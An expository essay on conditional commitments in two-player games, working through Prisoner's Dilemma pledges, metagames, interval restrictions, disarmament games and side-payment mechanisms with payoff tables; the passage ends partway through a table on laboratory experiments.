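# Conditional Commitments in Two-Player Games: How They Produce Cooperation and When They Are Stable

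## Commitment before play, and what makes it stable

In game theory, a player makes a commitment when he binds himself, before a game begins, to act in a certain way during it. He may sign a contract, publish a legally binding price, or hand the decision to an agent with irrevocable instructions. A commitment is conditional when his action depends on what the other player does or has committed to do. Contracts are the familiar example, as *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) points out, because each party agrees to honour the contract on condition that the other does too.

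Such commitments matter because many games end badly when no one is bound in advance, and two players can sometimes both do better by committing before play. But each player chooses a commitment in their own interest, as they would any other move, so an arrangement that benefits both is unstable if either could gain by committing to something else. Much of the theory therefore concerns which commitments are stable when each player chooses theirs with the other's in mind.

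### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is enough to show most of the ideas. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a gentler version. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each decides whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Both do better if they swap than if they both keep their caps, but each does better by keeping, whatever the other does.

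Call handing over "cooperating" and keeping "defecting", and call the players Row and Column. With Row's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for Column.

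A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing his own choice while the other's stays the same. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and neither worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because it raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. An outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement on it exists. Mutual cooperation is efficient, and even tossing a coin to decide who defects alone would not improve on it, because each player would get only 2.5 on average. An efficient outcome can be unfair, however. The outcome in which Row gets 5 and Column gets 0 is also efficient, because any change would leave Row with less.

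The least a player will accept is the lowest payoff the other player can hold him to when he replies as well as he can. A payoff at least this high is called individually rational. Here the minimum is 1, because the worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row's best reply is to defect too. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than this minimum, while a player who cooperates alone gets 0, which is below it.

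### Tying one's own hands

Suppose Column moves after seeing what Row has done. David Hume described this case long before Flood and Dresher. Two farmers have corn that ripens on successive days, and each could use the other's help, but the one who helps first expects nothing in return, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. The same reasoning applies in this game. If Row cooperates, Column can get 5 by defecting or 3 by cooperating, so he defects and Row gets 0. If Row defects, Column defects as well and each gets 1. Row expects Column to defect either way, so Row defects to get 1 rather than 0.

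Column is willing to promise to repay help with help, but Row has no reason to believe him. Subgame perfection makes this precise by requiring each player's plan to be a best reply from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Nash equilibrium only requires each plan to be a best reply from the start of the game. Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma twice. One always defects. The other plans to defect in both rounds, except that he would cooperate in the second if he himself had cooperated in the first. These plans form a Nash equilibrium because the exception never applies and so doesn't affect his payoff. They are not subgame perfect, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in the last round.

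A binding commitment changes the result by removing the later choice. Let Column tie himself to a rule before Row moves, and let Row see the rule:

| Column's rule | Row's best reply | Payoffs (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate whatever Row does | Defect | 5, 0 |
| Defect whatever Row does | Defect | 1, 1 |
| Do what Row did | Cooperate | 3, 3 |
| Do the opposite of what Row did | Defect | 5, 0 |

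Column's best choice is to imitate. He gets a payoff of 3 instead of 1 by giving up an option that would have yielded 5.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this paradox famous in the 1950s. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A negotiator who is free to give way invites pressure to do so, and he can avoid that pressure by making it impossible for himself to give way. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later traced the idea to graduate school, where he had read reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* but not the book itself. He had both conditional and unconditional choices in mind, although Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, find that he did not entirely settle an important detail, whether his players move in turn or at the same time.

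### A promise with a condition

When both players move at once, Column has no earlier action to imitate, and an unconditional promise to cooperate hurts the player who makes it. If Row binds himself to cooperate, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so Column defects. Row then gets 0, which is less than the 1 he would have got without a promise. Binding himself to defect changes nothing, since he would have defected anyway. If both players can make only unconditional promises, choosing a promise is the same as choosing an action, so they face the original dilemma again.

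What Row can do is make his action depend on Column's *commitment*. Let each player choose beforehand among three courses: flat cooperation, flat defection, and a pledge that reads "I cooperate if you have bound yourself by this same pledge; otherwise I defect." The payoffs follow from the original table:

| | Column pledges | Column cooperates flatly | Column defects flatly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row pledges** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
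| **Row cooperates flatly** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects flatly** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players pledge, each gets 3. A player who defects instead of pledging triggers the other's fallback and gets 1, and one who cooperates unconditionally gets 0. The pair of pledges is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and cannot punish each other later.

All of this depends on the pledges being binding. With both pledges in place, each player could still earn 5 by breaking his own, so declaring a pledge is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly questions why players who merely let each other see their intentions would carry them out when they would gain by ignoring them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as commitment devices, which differ greatly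 in how firmly they bind players.

### Conditions that contradict each other

The pledge responds to the other player's pledge. It is more natural to set a condition on the other player's *action*, but two such promises can be impossible to keep together. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise an item at 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor's price by 50. If the shops charge p and q, the promises require p = q − 50 and q = p − 50, so p = p − 100, which no price satisfies. Adjusting prices in turn would not help, because one shop would cut to 450, the other to 400, and so on without end.

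The dilemma has the same problem. If Row and Column each promise to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both honour the two promises, and the promises don't determine which one occurs. If Row promises to match Column's action and Column promises to do the opposite of Row's, no outcome honours both promises.

Each player has four possible rules (always cooperate, always defect, match, mismatch), which makes sixteen pairs. In the twelve pairs where at least one player's rule is constant, exactly one outcome is consistent with both rules. Two matchers have two consistent outcomes, as do two mismatchers, and the two pairs that combine a matcher with a mismatcher have none. The difficulty therefore arises only when both players condition on actions, but that is the case in which conditional commitment looked most promising.

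Bastianello and Ismail deal with this by stipulating what the players get. If only one outcome is consistent with the two rules, or if one of the consistent outcomes is at least as good for both players as every other, the players get that outcome. Otherwise they are in "disagreement", and each receives the worst payoff in the game, which in this dilemma is 0. Two matchers then cooperate, because both prefer 3 to 1. Neither gains by changing his rule, since always cooperating still gives him 3, always defecting gives 1, and mismatching gives 0. More generally, Bastianello and Ismail prove that in a two-player game, any outcome that gives each player at least what he can guarantee himself is an equilibrium outcome under this stipulation.

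That result depends heavily on the penalty. Someone has to impose it, and Bastianello and Ismail suggest a trusted third party or a shared understanding of what happens when the choices clash. They also observe that with four or more players the same penalty makes every outcome stable, even bad ones, because the players can choose rules under which any one player's deviation leads to disagreement. Since the penalty can then support any outcome, it does not explain why players would end up cooperating. Circularity must also be avoided in richer settings, such as the one in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, where players make even the disclosure of private facts depend on each other's commitments.

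### Howard's metagames

Nigel Howard was probably the first to study conditional strategies of this sort systematically, in a 1971 book. In the 2007 working paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues describe his difficulty as explaining how a player can react to a choice that the other makes at the same moment. Howard arranged the games in levels, so that a rule at one level responds only to moves at the level below. This means two rules never have to respond to each other.

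The bottom level is the ordinary dilemma. One level up, Column may choose any of the four rules while Row still picks a plain action. This has the same payoffs as Hume's farmers with no binding in advance, and its only equilibrium is mutual defection, because if Row cooperates, Column prefers a rule that defects. At the next level, Row responds to Column's *rule*, so Row's choice specifies whether to cooperate or defect against each of the four. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, in which Column chooses to match and Row cooperates against a matcher but defects against anyone else. Each gets 3, and neither can do better by switching. If Column switches to always defecting, he gets 1, and if he switches to either of the other rules, he cooperates against a defector and gets 0. If Row defects against the matcher, Column also defects and Row gets 1. Howard showed that an equilibrium with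 these payoffs exists at every higher level.

The construction is sound, but it is only a limited solution. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at the level where cooperation first appears, because if Row's list prescribes defection against every rule and Column always defects, neither can gain by changing only his own choice. The theory also does not specify how the players settle on a level or which of them becomes the matcher. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, conceded that the solution is not advice to a player, calling it "descriptive, not normative". Kalai and colleagues add that the approach found few applications, perhaps because of its complexity.

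### The choice of a commitment as a move

Howard's players choose rules, and shops choose advertisements in much the same way; in both cases the choice is a move in a larger game. The base game is the game the players would face if nobody could commit. In the commitment stage, which comes before it, they choose what to bind themselves to. The two together make up the commitment game. A player's moves in this game are the commitments open to him, the chosen commitments fix the actions in the base game, and the actions fix the payoffs. Commitments are stable when they form an equilibrium of the commitment game, which means that neither player could do better by choosing a different commitment, given how the other is committed to respond to it.

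Kalai and colleagues avoid circularity in such games by letting a commitment depend on the other player's commitment but not on the action that results from it. They also make commitment voluntary, so each player can decline and play the base game instead. In equilibrium, each player therefore gets at least his individually rational payoff, the most he can guarantee himself on his own, which is 1 in the dilemma.

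Three questions apply to any scheme of commitments. The first is whether either player can gain by changing only his own commitment. When both players pledge, neither can, but this result depends on which commitments are available. Adding a new one can undo the equilibrium by giving one player a profitable deviation.

Mutual defection also remains stable when players can pledge. If both players defect flatly, neither gains by switching to the pledge, because a pledge against a flat defector also yields 1. Players might still drift away from mutual defection when pledging is free, since in the table above the pledge never yields less than flat defection and sometimes yields more. But if the pledge costs even a small fee to draw up, a player facing a flat defector strictly prefers not to pledge. The players may then never reach cooperation, even though it is available and stable.

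Two commitments may not fit together because the players have different expectations. For example, if they use different forms of pledge, and each promises to cooperate only with someone who has made the same form of pledge, both defect. Commitments can also fail because of timing. Neither player gives a pledge if each waits to see the other's first, and both may be stuck with incompatible commitments if each hurries to bind himself to a demand that the other has already ruled out.

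Poor observation can also make pledges unstable. David Gauthier called players transparent when others can see their intentions completely. Nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but they may be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "translucent". We can use the dilemma's payoffs to calculate how much translucence the pledge needs. Suppose a player who intends to defect can pass as pledged with probability f. Against a player who has genuinely pledged, he gets 5 if the pretence works and 1 if it fails, for an average of 1 + 4f. If he pledged honestly he would get 3, provided that the players always recognise a genuine pledge. Pretending is therefore better for him when f exceeds one half, and the pledges are then no longer stable.

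## Ruling out some of one's own actions

The pledges in the Prisoner's Dilemma worked because each player could see the other's commitment and make his own depend on it. Many commitments are simpler and only rule out some of a player's own actions, whatever the other player does. For example, a firm builds a plant of limited capacity, a general burns the bridge behind his troops, or a candidate promises not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage. A player who still has several options can respond to the other player, but one who has promised a particular action cannot.

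Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, asked which outcomes two players can reach in this way. In their base game, each player picks a number from a range, such as a price or a tax rate. In the commitment stage before it, both players simultaneously and irrevocably cut their ranges down to smaller intervals, which may be single points. Each then sees the other's interval and picks a number from his own. Only these final choices affect the payoffs. Bade and colleagues call an outcome implementable if it results from a subgame perfect equilibrium of the two-stage game.

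They also assume that each player's payoff has a single peak for any given action of the other, so he does worse the further he moves from his best reply in either direction. If he has ruled out his best reply, he therefore chooses the endpoint of his interval closest to it.

### A price duopoly

Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing. Each sets a price between 0 and 1, and shop i sells 1 − p_i + p_j/2 units, so it loses customers when it raises its own price and gains some when its rival does. Its profit is p_i(1 − p_i + p_j/2), and its best reply to the rival's price is 1/2 + p_j/4. Each shop's price is a best reply to the other's when both charge 2/3, and each then earns 0.444. Their combined profit is highest when both charge 1 and each earns 0.5, but a shop whose rival charges 1 does best by charging 0.75, which earns it 0.5625.

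Now suppose shop 1 binds itself to a single price while shop 2 keeps its whole range. Shop 1 can work out shop 2's reply to any price it fixes, so it maximises p_1(5/4 − 7p_1/8) and chooses 5/7, or about 0.714. Shop 2 replies with 19/28, or about 0.679. Shop 1 earns 0.446 and shop 2 earns 0.460, both more than the 0.444 each earned before. Neither wants to change its commitment, because shop 1 has picked the best point on shop 2's reply curve and shop 2 is already giving its best reply to a fixed price.

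### Why someone must be on his best reply

Suppose both shops rule out every price below 0.9. Each would like to charge less, so both charge 0.9 and earn 0.495, nearly the joint maximum.

This is not stable. If shop 1 binds itself to 0.89 instead, shop 2 would like to answer with about 0.72, but it has ruled that out and stays at 0.9. Shop 1's earnings then rise to 0.498. Any outcome in which neither player gives his best reply is unstable for the same reason. Each player must be at an edge of his own interval, since otherwise he would move closer to his best reply. A player at an edge doesn't react to a small change by the other, so the other can safely commit to an action slightly nearer his own best reply. Bade and colleagues conclude that in any implementable outcome at least one player gives his best reply in the original game.

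### Four commitments are enough

Bade and colleagues show that it is enough to check four of the infinitely many pairs of intervals that contain a given outcome. In what they call a simple commitment, one player fixes a single action, and the other rules out every action above his best reply to it (a cap) or every action below that reply (a floor). Either player can be the one who fixes his action, so there are four simple commitments to check.

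To see why, take any stable pair of intervals in which player 2 ends up on his best reply. Player 1 can replace his interval with the single action he was already going to take. Player 2 still has nothing to gain by deviating, and player 1 gains no new reason to deviate because he faces the same interval as before. Player 2's interval can then be replaced with a cap or a floor. Any outcome player 1 prefers requires player 2 to choose either more or less than he is willing to. If player 1 wants more, a cap is harmless because it can only lower player 2's replies, moving them further from what player 1 wants. If he wants less, a floor is harmless because it can only raise them.

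This gives a test for any outcome:

1. If neither player is on his best reply, the outcome is not implementable.
2. If both are, it is a Nash equilibrium of the base game and is implementable, since each player can simply fix his own equilibrium action.
3. If only one is, fix the other player's action, and consider in turn a cap and a floor on the range of the player who is on his best reply.
4. The outcome is implementable if, under the cap or under the floor, the player with the fixed action could not do better by fixing a different one.

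In the duopoly, consider the outcome where shop 1 charges 0.7 and shop 2 charges 0.675. Shop 2 is on its best reply and shop 1 is not, so we fix shop 1's price. Suppose shop 2 caps its price at 0.675. If shop 1 raises its price, shop 2 cannot follow, and shop 1 earns less because 0.7 is already above its best reply to 0.675. If shop 1 cuts its price, shop 2 lowers its price too and shop 1 again earns less, so the outcome passes. A floor at 0.675 would have failed, because shop 1 could cut its price to 0.67 without shop 2 following, and earn 0.447 instead of 0.446.

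Bade and colleagues find every implementable outcome for games like this one, in which each player's best reply rises with the other's action and each gains when the other's action rises. When there is a single Nash equilibrium, these outcomes are the points on the follower's reply curve from that equilibrium to the outcome with a leader. In the duopoly, the leader's price can therefore be anywhere from 2/3 to 5/7. Both shops earn more as it approaches 5/7, where the follower needs no cap. Letting the players choose intervals adds many stable outcomes here, but none is better for both than the outcome with a leader.

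### The Prisoner's Dilemma, and a threat worth keeping

Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails the first step of the test because neither player is playing his best reply. If both players rule out defection, either would gain by keeping it available, since he could then defect and get 5 instead of 3. Partial cooperation also fails when each player chooses a degree of cooperation and always does better by cooperating less. At least one player must be playing his best reply, which is zero cooperation. Since he stays at zero whatever the other does, the other has no reason to cooperate either.

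A further action can change this, even one that nobody would want to use. Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, add one called Painful to a dilemma in which the lone defector gets 4:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Row plays Painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

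Defect is still each player's best response to every action. Suppose Row now rules it out. If Column keeps Defect and plays it, Row's best remaining response is Painful, and each player gets 0.5. If Column also rules out Defect, cooperating becomes the best action for both, and each gets 3. Column therefore rules it out too, and since Row can foresee this, Row is right to rule it out first.

In Deng and Conitzer's version the players take turns, but this bargain also works if both drop Defect at the same moment. A player who secretly meant to keep Defect would again meet Painful and get 0.5. The bargain holds because the remaining actions lie far apart. In the model with intervals and single peaks, a player can deviate by an amount too small to provoke a response, whereas here keeping Defect moves the other player all the way from Cooperate to Painful.

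Renou's *Commitment games* (2009) allows one round of such restrictions in a broader class of games. Dutta and Ishii's *Coordinating by Not Committing* (2013) describes the trade-off in Renou's work. A player wants to remove enough actions to make his intended choice credible, but keep enough to deter the other player. In the basic prisoner's dilemma he cannot do both, because the only action that could punish a defector is defection, and a player who keeps that action will use it.

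### Better for both, but not efficient

Bade and colleagues apply their model to tax treaties. Two countries each finance public goods by taxing capital that moves freely between them. A country that undercuts the other attracts capital, so both end up with lower rates than either would like. In their reading, a treaty sets an interval of permitted rates for each country, and each parliament ratifies only if its country's limits are a best reply to the other's. The limits bind once they are national law. Real treaties often set limits instead of exact values. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, bound countries to cut their emissions by an average of "at least" 5% from 1990 levels.

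In this model, a country's best tax rate rises with the other country's, as in the price duopoly, and the results are similar. Every stable treaty other than the original equilibrium leaves both countries better off, and none is efficient. The model of tax policy is very simple, and it leaves out how the two governments choose among the many stable treaties.

That choice matters because each side would prefer the other to lead. Suppose each shop in the duopoly either fixes its price at 5/7 or keeps all its prices open:

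| | Shop 2 fixes 5/7 | Shop 2 keeps every price |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop 1 fixes 5/7** | 0.459, 0.459 | 0.446, 0.460 |
| **Shop 1 keeps every price** | 0.460, 0.446 | 0.444, 0.444 |

If each player waits for the other to lead, they end up at the original equilibrium. If both lead, each earns almost as much as a follower, though either would then prefer not to have restricted its own actions. Two restrictions can never contradict each other, unlike two promises to undercut, because each player always has an action left to play. The players therefore lose little if they miscoordinate in this example.

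The inefficiency is harder to escape. At 5/7 and 19/28, both shops would gain if each charged 0.72, since each would then earn 0.461. But neither would be playing its best reply, so that pair of prices is not implementable. Bade and colleagues prove that in games with smooth payoffs, implementable outcomes away from the ends of the ranges are inefficient in all but exceptional cases. Roughly, this is because the follower is at the top of his payoff curve, so a small change in his action barely lowers his own payoff but normally has a much larger effect on the leader's. The leader can compensate him with a much smaller change of his own and still gain. Such a trade is nearly always available, but the players cannot bind themselves to it by restricting their own actions.

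Restrictions can't always improve on the original equilibrium. If best replies always move in one direction, and each player's payoff always moves in one direction with the other's action, restrictions can make both players better off only where having a leader would already do so. Bade and colleagues give an example outside these conditions in which an interval is needed. Player 2 would like to lead and drive player 1's action and payoff down to zero. Player 1 prevents this by ruling out any action below 8/9. Player 2 then does best to choose 1/9, and the payoffs are 1.78 and −17.79, compared with 1.33 and −19.52 in the only Nash equilibrium.

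### When bad equilibria survive

Since each player can commit to his own equilibrium action, every Nash equilibrium of the base game remains stable, including the bad ones. Suppose two hunters can each hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets 3. If only one does, he gets nothing and the other gets 2. If both hunt hares, each gets 1. When both commit to the hare, neither gains by committing to something else.

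Dutta and Ishii change the rules so that restricting one's actions slightly reduces one's payoff, and players may go on restricting their actions for as many rounds as they like. A player may also give up his power to make further commitments, which Dutta and Ishii call committing to not commit. The commitment stage ends when every player who can still restrict his actions declines to.

The small cost undermines the bad equilibrium. If you commit to the hare, I would hunt the hare anyway, so I save the fee by not committing. If neither of us has committed and we both expect to hunt hares, I can pay the fee and commit to the stag, after which you will join me. This reasoning doesn't exclude subtler arrangements, in which players remove the good action and keep others for punishment, and most of the proof deals with those. Dutta and Ishii show that in stag hunts and pure coordination games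 the efficient outcome is the only one left, provided that the cost is small enough and the players don't randomise over their commitments. The option to commit is enough to produce this result, even if neither hunter uses it.

This reverses the effect that a fee had on the pledges in the previous section, where it made players less willing to leave mutual defection. The effects differ because stag hunting is already an equilibrium, and the hunters only have to settle on it. Dutta and Ishii find that the power to restrict one's actions does not improve outcomes in every game.

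### Many small steps

Perhaps players could reach cooperation gradually, each giving up a little at a time and seeing whether the other did the same, so that neither ever had much at stake. The idea goes back at least to Schelling. Bade and colleagues examine it by letting players narrow their intervals over any fixed number of rounds before they play. They find that exactly the same outcomes are implementable as with one round. They kept this result in the journal version, *Bilateral commitment* (2009).

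The argument resembles the earlier one. Suppose neither player ends up on his best reply. In the last round in which either player tightens the limit that ends up binding him, that player could instead fix an action slightly nearer his best reply and do better. The other player makes his own last relevant cut in that round or earlier, so he can neither undo it nor withhold a later concession in response. One player must therefore be on his best reply. The other could have fixed any single action in the first round, so the final outcome must be at least as good for him as the outcome of fixing any such action, which is the same condition as in the one-round game.

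Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, get a different answer because their players receive a payoff in every period and the game has no last period. Each player chooses a level of cooperation that he can later raise but never lower. Raising it reduces his own payoff and increases the other player's. A player cannot punish his partner by withdrawing cooperation already given, but he can refuse to increase it.

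In one of their examples, a player's payoff in each period is the other's level minus half the square of his own. Both would do best if each chose a level of 1. Suppose a payoff next period is worth 0.8 of the same payoff now. The best symmetric path then starts at 0.4, goes on to 0.5 and about 0.56, and rises slowly towards 0.8 without reaching it. A player who refuses the first step gets 0.4 in that period and every later one, because neither player raises his level again. If he takes the step, he gets only 0.32 at first, but his payoff climbs towards 0.48, and the discounted value of the two streams is the same. The path can't jump straight to a high level, because no further increases would be left to reward the jump.

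It also cannot reach 1 in this example, because near that level a further joint increase brings almost no net gain, while skipping one's own increase still saves a real cost. More patient players get closer to 1. Bade and colleagues describe Lockwood and Thomas's game as finitely repeated, but it is infinitely repeated. The difference matters. Lockwood and Thomas point out that in a closely related game of contributions to a public project, nobody would contribute in a known last period, so nobody would contribute in the one before, and so on back to the start.

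Deng and Conitzer show that payments along the way are not essential in the ordinary dilemma. In their model, the players take turns lowering a cap on their own probability of defecting, and play the game only once, after the last reduction. Each player then defects with the highest probability his cap allows. If Row's cap is p and Column's is q, Row's expected payoff is 3 + p − 3q. Lowering his own cap by 0.1 therefore reduces his expected payoff by 0.1, and he gains 0.3 when Column does the same. If both players know which step is the last, the player due to take it has no reason to, so the other player has no reason to take the step before it, and so on back to the first.

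Deng and Conitzer end the process at random. Suppose there is a one in three chance after each step that disarmament stops and the players must play. A player who lowers his cap immediately reduces his own payoff, but there is a two in three chance that the other player then lowers his cap, which raises that payoff by three times as much per unit. Each can then halve his cap at every turn, and neither gains by stopping early. If the steps shrank any faster, the second player's expected gain would be smaller than his loss. As the chance of stopping after each step falls towards zero, both players' expected payoffs approach 3.

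A cap on a probability is also an interval restriction. Bade and colleagues exclude randomised actions from their model because payoffs from them generally lack a strict single peak, but their reasoning still applies to the dilemma because defecting more often is always strictly better for the player who does it. Cooperation is possible here because the ending is uncertain; taking turns would not have helped while the last step was known.

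Deng and Conitzer also prove that, with an unlimited number of steps, players can do at least as well as any possible pair of payoffs that gives each more than he can guarantee himself. With a long but fixed number of steps they can get close, if one tolerates small gains from deviating. Few people could bind themselves to defect at most 40% of the time, so Deng and Conitzer suggest thinking of the cap as a share of one's resources. In their sequel, *Disarmament Games With Resource*, players give up resources instead of strategies, and a similar result holds if they can give up fractions of a resource. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead uses disarmament to find changes that are certain to leave every player better off.

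The general result places a weaker condition on the players' threats than the model of Bade and colleagues does. Deng and Conitzer require only a Nash equilibrium, so a player may threaten to hold a deviator to his minimum even if carrying out the threat would hurt the punisher too. In the dilemma this makes no difference, because the punishment is to defect as often as one's cap allows, which a player would do anyway. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because if each player expects the other never to lower his cap, neither gains by lowering his own.

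## Promising payments that depend on what is played

Ruling out actions could not make cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player would rather keep defection available. A promise of payment leaves every action available but changes the payoffs. In this section, promises are binding, and a payment of 2 lowers the payer's payoff by 2 and raises the recipient's by 2.

### Paying the other player to cooperate

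Suppose Row and Column each promise, before they play, "I pay you 2 if you cooperate." If both cooperate, the two payments cancel out. If only one cooperates, the defector hands over 2 of his 5. The game becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 whatever he does. If Column defects, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium and mutual defection is not.

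Neither player gains by changing his promise. If Row lowers his to 1.5, Column gets 2.5 by cooperating with him and 3 by defecting, so Column defects. Row still earns Column's 2 by cooperating, and ends up with 2 instead of 3. If Row raises his promise to 2.5, Column cooperates as before and Row has 2.5 left. (After the cut to 1.5 there is also an equilibrium in which Row defects and Column cooperates, but it has Row choosing an action that never pays him more than cooperating and could pay him less.)

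Mutual defection is not stable either. If nobody promises anything and both expect to defect, Row can offer Column just over 1 for cooperating. Column accepts, because he would get only 1 by defecting, and Row defects and keeps almost 4. Either player can also secure almost 3 by promising slightly more than 2, which makes the other cooperate whatever he expects, and then defecting for 5 less the payment. Each player must therefore get at least 3 in any subgame perfect equilibrium. Only mutual cooperation produces the necessary total of 6, so both players cooperate and get 3 each. With the pledges of the first section, by contrast, mutual defection remained stable alongside cooperation.

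These promises are a simple case of what Varian called compensation mechanisms in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (1994). An externality is an effect of one person's choice on someone else that he has no reason to consider, such as the damage a rancher's cattle do to a neighbouring farmer's crops. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, the farmer will pay the rancher to keep the cattle away whenever the damage exceeds the benefit of letting them stray. Varian's mechanism sets rules for that bargaining. In the general version, each player names a price for his own choice and another for the other player's, and pays a penalty if the two players name different prices for his own choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma needs only the simple promises. No regulator has to know the payoffs, but the players do, because Row cannot choose the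 right promise without knowing what Column would gain by defecting.

### Payments that depend on both actions

In Varian's scheme, Row's payment depends only on what Column does. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, let players promise any payment for any combination of actions, including their own. This extra freedom makes cooperation unstable.

Start from the two promises of 2, and let Row replace his with a different one: "I pay you 2 if I cooperate, and 1.1 if I defect and you cooperate." The first half looks pointless, but it cancels Column's promise by handing the money straight back. Without it, Column's 2 would tempt Row to cooperate, and Column, foreseeing this, would defect and leave him with 2. With it, the game is:

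| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Row now does better by defecting whatever Column does. Column expects this and cooperates, because he gets 1.1 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. Row ends up with 3.9, and he can get as close to 4 as he likes by lowering the offer towards 1. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, is therefore no longer stable.

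Column can do the same. If both replace their promises in this way, a player who defects alone gets 5.9 and a player who cooperates alone gets −0.9, so both defect and get 1. Two promises of payment can produce a game that neither player wanted, but they never contradict each other, as two promises to match or undercut can, because the payments are added together.

Jackson and Wilkie's theorem for two players builds on this cancelling. Since a player can always return what the other has promised him, he can do at least as well as if only he could make promises. His floor is the payoff he could secure in that case. An outcome can be stable only if each player's payoff, after any payments, is at least his floor. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with suitable promises, any combination of actions that meets this condition is stable.

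In the dilemma each player's floor is 4, in the sense that he can secure any payoff below 4. If only Row makes promises, he offers Column just over 1 for cooperating and defects himself. He can't do better, because Column can always get at least 1 by defecting, and the two of them have only 5 to share when Column cooperates alone. The two floors add up to 8, but the best total in the game is 6. No pair of definite promises is therefore stable, whether or not it leads to mutual cooperation, because at least one player always has a better promise to make. This argument doesn't apply if the players randomise over their promises, since neither then knows what he has to cancel.

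Cooperation is restored if a player who cooperates alone gets −2 instead of 0. Row must then pay Column just over 3 to make him cooperate while Row defects, which leaves Row with less than 2. This lowers Row's floor to 2, below the 3 he gets from mutual cooperation.

The original promises of 2 are enough to hold it there. Whatever Row promises instead, Column can still defect. If Row cooperates, defecting gives Column at least 3 after he pays Row the 2. The total is never more than 6, so Row gets at most 3. If Row defects, Column can get at least 1 and the total is at most 3, so Row gets at most 2.

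In a symmetric dilemma, mutual cooperation is stable when a player gains at least as much by defecting against a defector as by defecting against a cooperator. In the standard dilemma these gains are 1 and 2, so cooperation fails. If the payoff for cooperating alone is −2, the gains are 3 and 2, and cooperation is stable. A player who is badly hurt by cooperating alone would need a large payment to do it, so the other player can't profit by defecting and paying him to cooperate.

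Promises can also ruin an outcome that needed no help. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give the example of two drivers heading towards each other:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff, 3, comes from the equilibrium in which Row swerves and Column goes straight. But Row can promise to pay Column 20 if that happens. Row would then lose 19 by swerving when Column goes straight, so he goes straight whatever Column does, and Column's best response is to swerve. Row gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, but the total falls to 2.

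With three or more players, promises can be made harder to cancel. Suppose Column promises to pay Row a large sum if Column departs from the agreed action. Row can induce the departure at no extra cost by offering the same sum back. If Column promises the sum to a third player instead, Row would have to cover Column's loss with his own money. Jackson and Wilkie show that with three or more players, every equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises remains stable, and that if such an equilibrium exists, promises can also support an efficient outcome. Inefficient equilibria can also remain.

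### Promised payments in the laboratory

James Andreoni and Hal Varian ran the first experiment on the compensation mechanism in the Prisoner's Dilemma, published in 1999. Their subjects first played the game without payments, then played it with the option to promise payments for each other's cooperation. One player got 6 from mutual cooperation, 9 from defecting alone and 3 from mutual defection. The other got 7, 11 and 4. Either player got 0 from cooperating alone. In theory, the first player should promise 4 and the second 3. The cooperation rate rose from 26% without promises to 50% with them.

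Those equilibrium promises leave each player exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If promises must be whole numbers there is a second equilibrium, in which each player adds one unit and cooperation becomes strictly better for both. Either way there is little variation to study, and Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, chose three games in which many different pairs of promises are consistent with cooperation. This is their Game 1, first as it stands and then after the row player has promised 12 and the column player 16:

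| Game 1 | No promises | Promises of 12 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 40, 52 | 44, 48 |
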